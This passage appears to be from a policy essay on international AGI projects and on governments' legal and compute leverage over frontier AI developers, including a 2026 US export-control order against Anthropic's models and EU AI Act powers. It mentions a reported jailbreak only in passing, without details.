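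Belfield replies that four or five companies already dominate frontier AI, and that rising costs will narrow the field whatever governments do. He thinks several democratic governments would watch each other, with help from Congress and the courts. This check is fairly weak if the United States makes the decisions and its allies can only complain or leave. Forethought's 2026 plan proposes stronger checks. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, but releasing a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Each founder's leaders could shut down the data centres, and no country could decrypt a model alone, if engineers can make that work. But half of the data centres would be in the United States, and a remote switch may not stop a government that physically controls them.

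A joint project would give spies an obvious target, and each new member country would bring more people who might leak. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, was a British citizen. Belfield answers that the United States already shares sensitive intelligence with close allies, and that in 2024 no AI company could reliably keep out criminal gangs or disloyal staff, let alone foreign states. A government could impose strict vetting and windowless secure rooms, though he admits this would put off some researchers. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* suggests that China would probably find it harder to steal models from a merged project, but might also put more effort into trying.

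Secrecy is particularly awkward for MAGIC because membership would be open to every state. Hausenloy and colleagues would let all members share the results but admit only selected researchers to the sensitive work. That is sensible, but most members would have to trust a laboratory they can't inspect.

International projects are also known for being slow, and Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 became notorious for delays and extra costs. Intelsat is the best counterexample. Its founders signed two years after Congress acted, and the first satellite went up eight months later. They managed this by starting with a small group and postponing the hardest arguments, and COMSAT had ordered the satellite before they signed. Hausenloy and colleagues would welcome some delay, since MAGIC is supposed to stop whenever it can't show that the next step is safe, though stopping is safe only if nobody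 outside the ban can catch up.

China is the most likely to do so. Hausenloy and colleagues hope that China would lead MAGIC with the United States. Belfield would exclude China because of the risk of espionage, and relies on chip controls to hold it back. Those controls haven't kept Chinese developers far from the frontier, as Kimi K3 showed in 2026, so every month of testing would reduce the project's lead. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* also warns that a merger might provoke China to blockade Taiwan, and that pausing the project would be politically harder if it had been sold to the public as a race against China. Belfield's answer is to share test results and allow inspections, much as arms-control treaties do. It would also be hard to keep a training run secret in a project with many partners. Forethought would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier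 for China to join later.

Washington's consent matters even more, and Washington would be giving up some control over an industry that American companies lead. Forethought thinks the US might agree in return for money, foreign researchers and a guaranteed supply of chips, and notes that the US chose to share Intelsat before any ally pressed it to. But Forethought accepts that the allies' threats look far-fetched today and would become believable mainly if governments thought AGI was close. Belfield ranks an allied project as less feasible than a private or purely national one.

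Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside but outline how MAGIC could be created. The United States and a few other countries would first ban the largest training runs at home, then turn those bans into a treaty and create MAGIC under it. American developers would therefore face legal limits before anyone had chosen a site for the facility.

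## Terms set by law: the US order on Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic tighten the safeguards on a new model and promise officials more access to future ones. This took 18 days and required no public compute. It shows how much a state can get from a frontier developer by law alone, although lawyers dispute whether the order was lawful.

### From the order to its withdrawal

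Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations, which were to use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the government learned of it.

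On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed, according to Reuters' account of the letter in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models on sale.

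The two sides disagree about what led to the order. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were sound, the order did little to keep this capability from attackers.

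On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he could change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions until 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again the next day, but was still coordinating with the government over which other partners should get Mythos 5.

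### Why lawyers disputed the order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. The department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

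Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

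The main dispute is whether using a model from abroad counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau said that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

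The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would make access an export. Under the regulations, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States isn't an export, even though a skilled engineer could partly reconstruct the source code from it.

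The order also covered far more people than the military-intelligence rule seems to justify. That rule concerns a list of particular countries, but Lutnick's restrictions applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Russian officer. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act requires for new controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

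In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the order's legal basis plausible and argued that export law applies most clearly to the model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But controlling only the weights would not have affected ordinary users. It would mainly have kept some of Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model, including people the company might have needed to fix the flaw.

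A court might have settled some of this. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, leaving a judge little to overturn. Anthropic had complied immediately and negotiated. The order therefore worked without anyone establishing that it was legal, because a company facing criminal penalties could hardly keep selling the models during a legal challenge.

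### What the government obtained

The most concrete result was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of danger. Anthropic says it blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers bear part of the burden.

Anthropic also made four commitments. It will give officials expanded early access to models that matter for national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before general release. It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, work with other developers on a voluntary standard, and set up teams for joint research, for which it promised the government "a significant compute allocation". This reverses the idea behind a CERN for AI, since the developer would supply compute to the state.

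It is hard to tell how much of this was new. Anthropic had already spent nearly two years working with the government on pre-release model testing, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested and approved Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic's published commitments include no penalty for breaking them.

The order on Anthropic's models probably influenced other companies too. A presidential order of 2 June had announced a voluntary process in which developers could give officials access to a model up to 30 days before its release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow that process. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the administration also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI complained that such government reviews were not sustainable.

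The leverage test needs another term to cover this case. The government offered no compute, so q and D were both zero. What Anthropic stood to lose was its sales, which can be called S:

V = 0 × (m − p) + 0 + S = S

A generous upper limit for 18 days is Anthropic's entire revenue at the rate of the following quarter:

$16.96 billion × 18 ÷ 92 ≈ $3.3 billion

The real loss must have been much smaller because the older models were still on sale. But when Anthropic was negotiating, it didn't know how long the order would last. A permanent ban on selling its best models could cost about as much as losing its place at the frontier, which was $14 billion a year in the earlier example. Adding a classifier and giving testers more access would cost far less.

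### Who paid for it

The order cost taxpayers very little but harmed Anthropic's customers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, usually with no right to compensation. Security teams lost a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

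The order also hurt America's reputation as a supplier. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model and advertised that anyone could use it across borders. Japan's Sakana promised customers frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these launches as responses to the order. That is plausible for the advertising, but the companies must have started work on the models earlier.

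CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers. Anthropic's revenue in the next quarter suggests that they didn't leave in large numbers. But governments take longer to change suppliers and may put more weight on the risk of a sudden withdrawal.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has had more orderly powers over general-purpose models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, since 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $68 billion in turnover, roughly Anthropic's current annual rate, the maximum fine would be about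 $2 billion, compared with the $0.8 billion rental discount in the earlier example. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts the EU's published rules with the American process for early access, whose threshold is classified.

### Law compared with public compute

| | Law | Public compute |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers based in the country or selling there | Developers that choose to rent |
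| Can a developer refuse? | Only by leaving the market, winning in court or accepting the penalty | Yes, if it can find compute elsewhere |
| What the state learns | What it can find out from tests and documents | How to run a large cluster; more about models only if the contract allows tests |
| How long the terms last | Days for some orders, often years for a statute | The length of the contract |

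Law has its biggest advantage over a public computing facility with companies like Google, which has no reason to rent from a government but must obey the law wherever it operates. A law can also bind all developers equally, so each loses less from a delay. Lutnick's order lacked this advantage because it named only one company. China comes closer to equal treatment by requiring a security assessment and registration before a developer offers a generative AI service to the public. More than 700 large models had completed registration by the end of 2025.

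But export law worked well against Anthropic partly because Anthropic is an American company that doesn't release its model weights. No order could have recalled an open model such as Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to American controls on encryption software in the 1990s, which largely collapsed by 2000 because people could easily copy and share the software. Public compute has the same limitation, since people can run downloaded models on other machines.

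A state without frontier developers has weaker legal tools. It can restrict sales at home, but its own businesses and public services would then lose the model, and a developer might leave a small market rather than delay a release worldwide. The EU's market is large enough to make leaving expensive. For a smaller country, cheap compute could usefully supplement the law, especially with start-ups that haven't yet chosen where to settle.

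Governments also need technical knowledge to use the law. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis of Fable 5, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Without such testers, officials have to rely on what developers and their competitors tell them. Running public machines and training models on them would help a government develop this expertise. That is probably the best argument for combining compute with law, though a testing centre needs far fewer GPUs than a CERN for AI.

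A more serious problem is that the government could use such orders arbitrarily. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national-security blacklist. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. These events don't prove that the security concern was a pretext, but the government published no standard for checking its decision. A rental contract would at least set the conditions in advance, and a tenant could sue if the government broke it.

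A good statute could do the same for everyone. Shortly before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, thinks the government will have to keep improvising with export controls until Congress passes a law. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that in July Ted Lieu, one of the four members of Congress who questioned Lutnick's order, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" with a Republican colleague.

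### European facilities on American chips

European governments that build large computing facilities will also have to follow American rules, because the chips come from American companies. The Commission's letters of intent with chipmakers don't change that. A Commerce Department rule on remote access to advanced chips, in effect since 19 November 2026, requires suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a data centre's refusal to provide information about its customers is enough for the department to presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

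The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's published specifications give an H100 about 15,800 units:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is less than 1 per cent of the minimum final size of a large EU gigafactory. Under the rule, European operators can still buy American chips and rent them to European companies, but they will have to check even fairly small customers on behalf of the American government, which has contributed nothing to the sites. The rule also applies to chips already in use. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to obtain licences, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

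Washington could also stop American developers from using a European site for their best models. To run Claude in a gigafactory, Anthropic would normally have to send its weights there, and weights are the part of a model that export law covers most clearly. The November rule removed the Biden administration's control on advanced weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so export law is not an immediate obstacle. But the department could restrict the transfer with another private letter. If a European government offered Anthropic a place at a gigafactory in return for accepting outside testing, the US government could forbid Anthropic to accept the offer.

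The Commission's power to keep a model off the European market doesn't depend on where the developer got its chips. Europe could instead use public compute to keep services running if Washington withdraws an American model again. A hospital or ministry could switch to an open model on European machines. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to Galileo, the satellite navigation system Europe built because the United States could deny access to GPS in a crisis, even though GPS was free and belonged to an ally.
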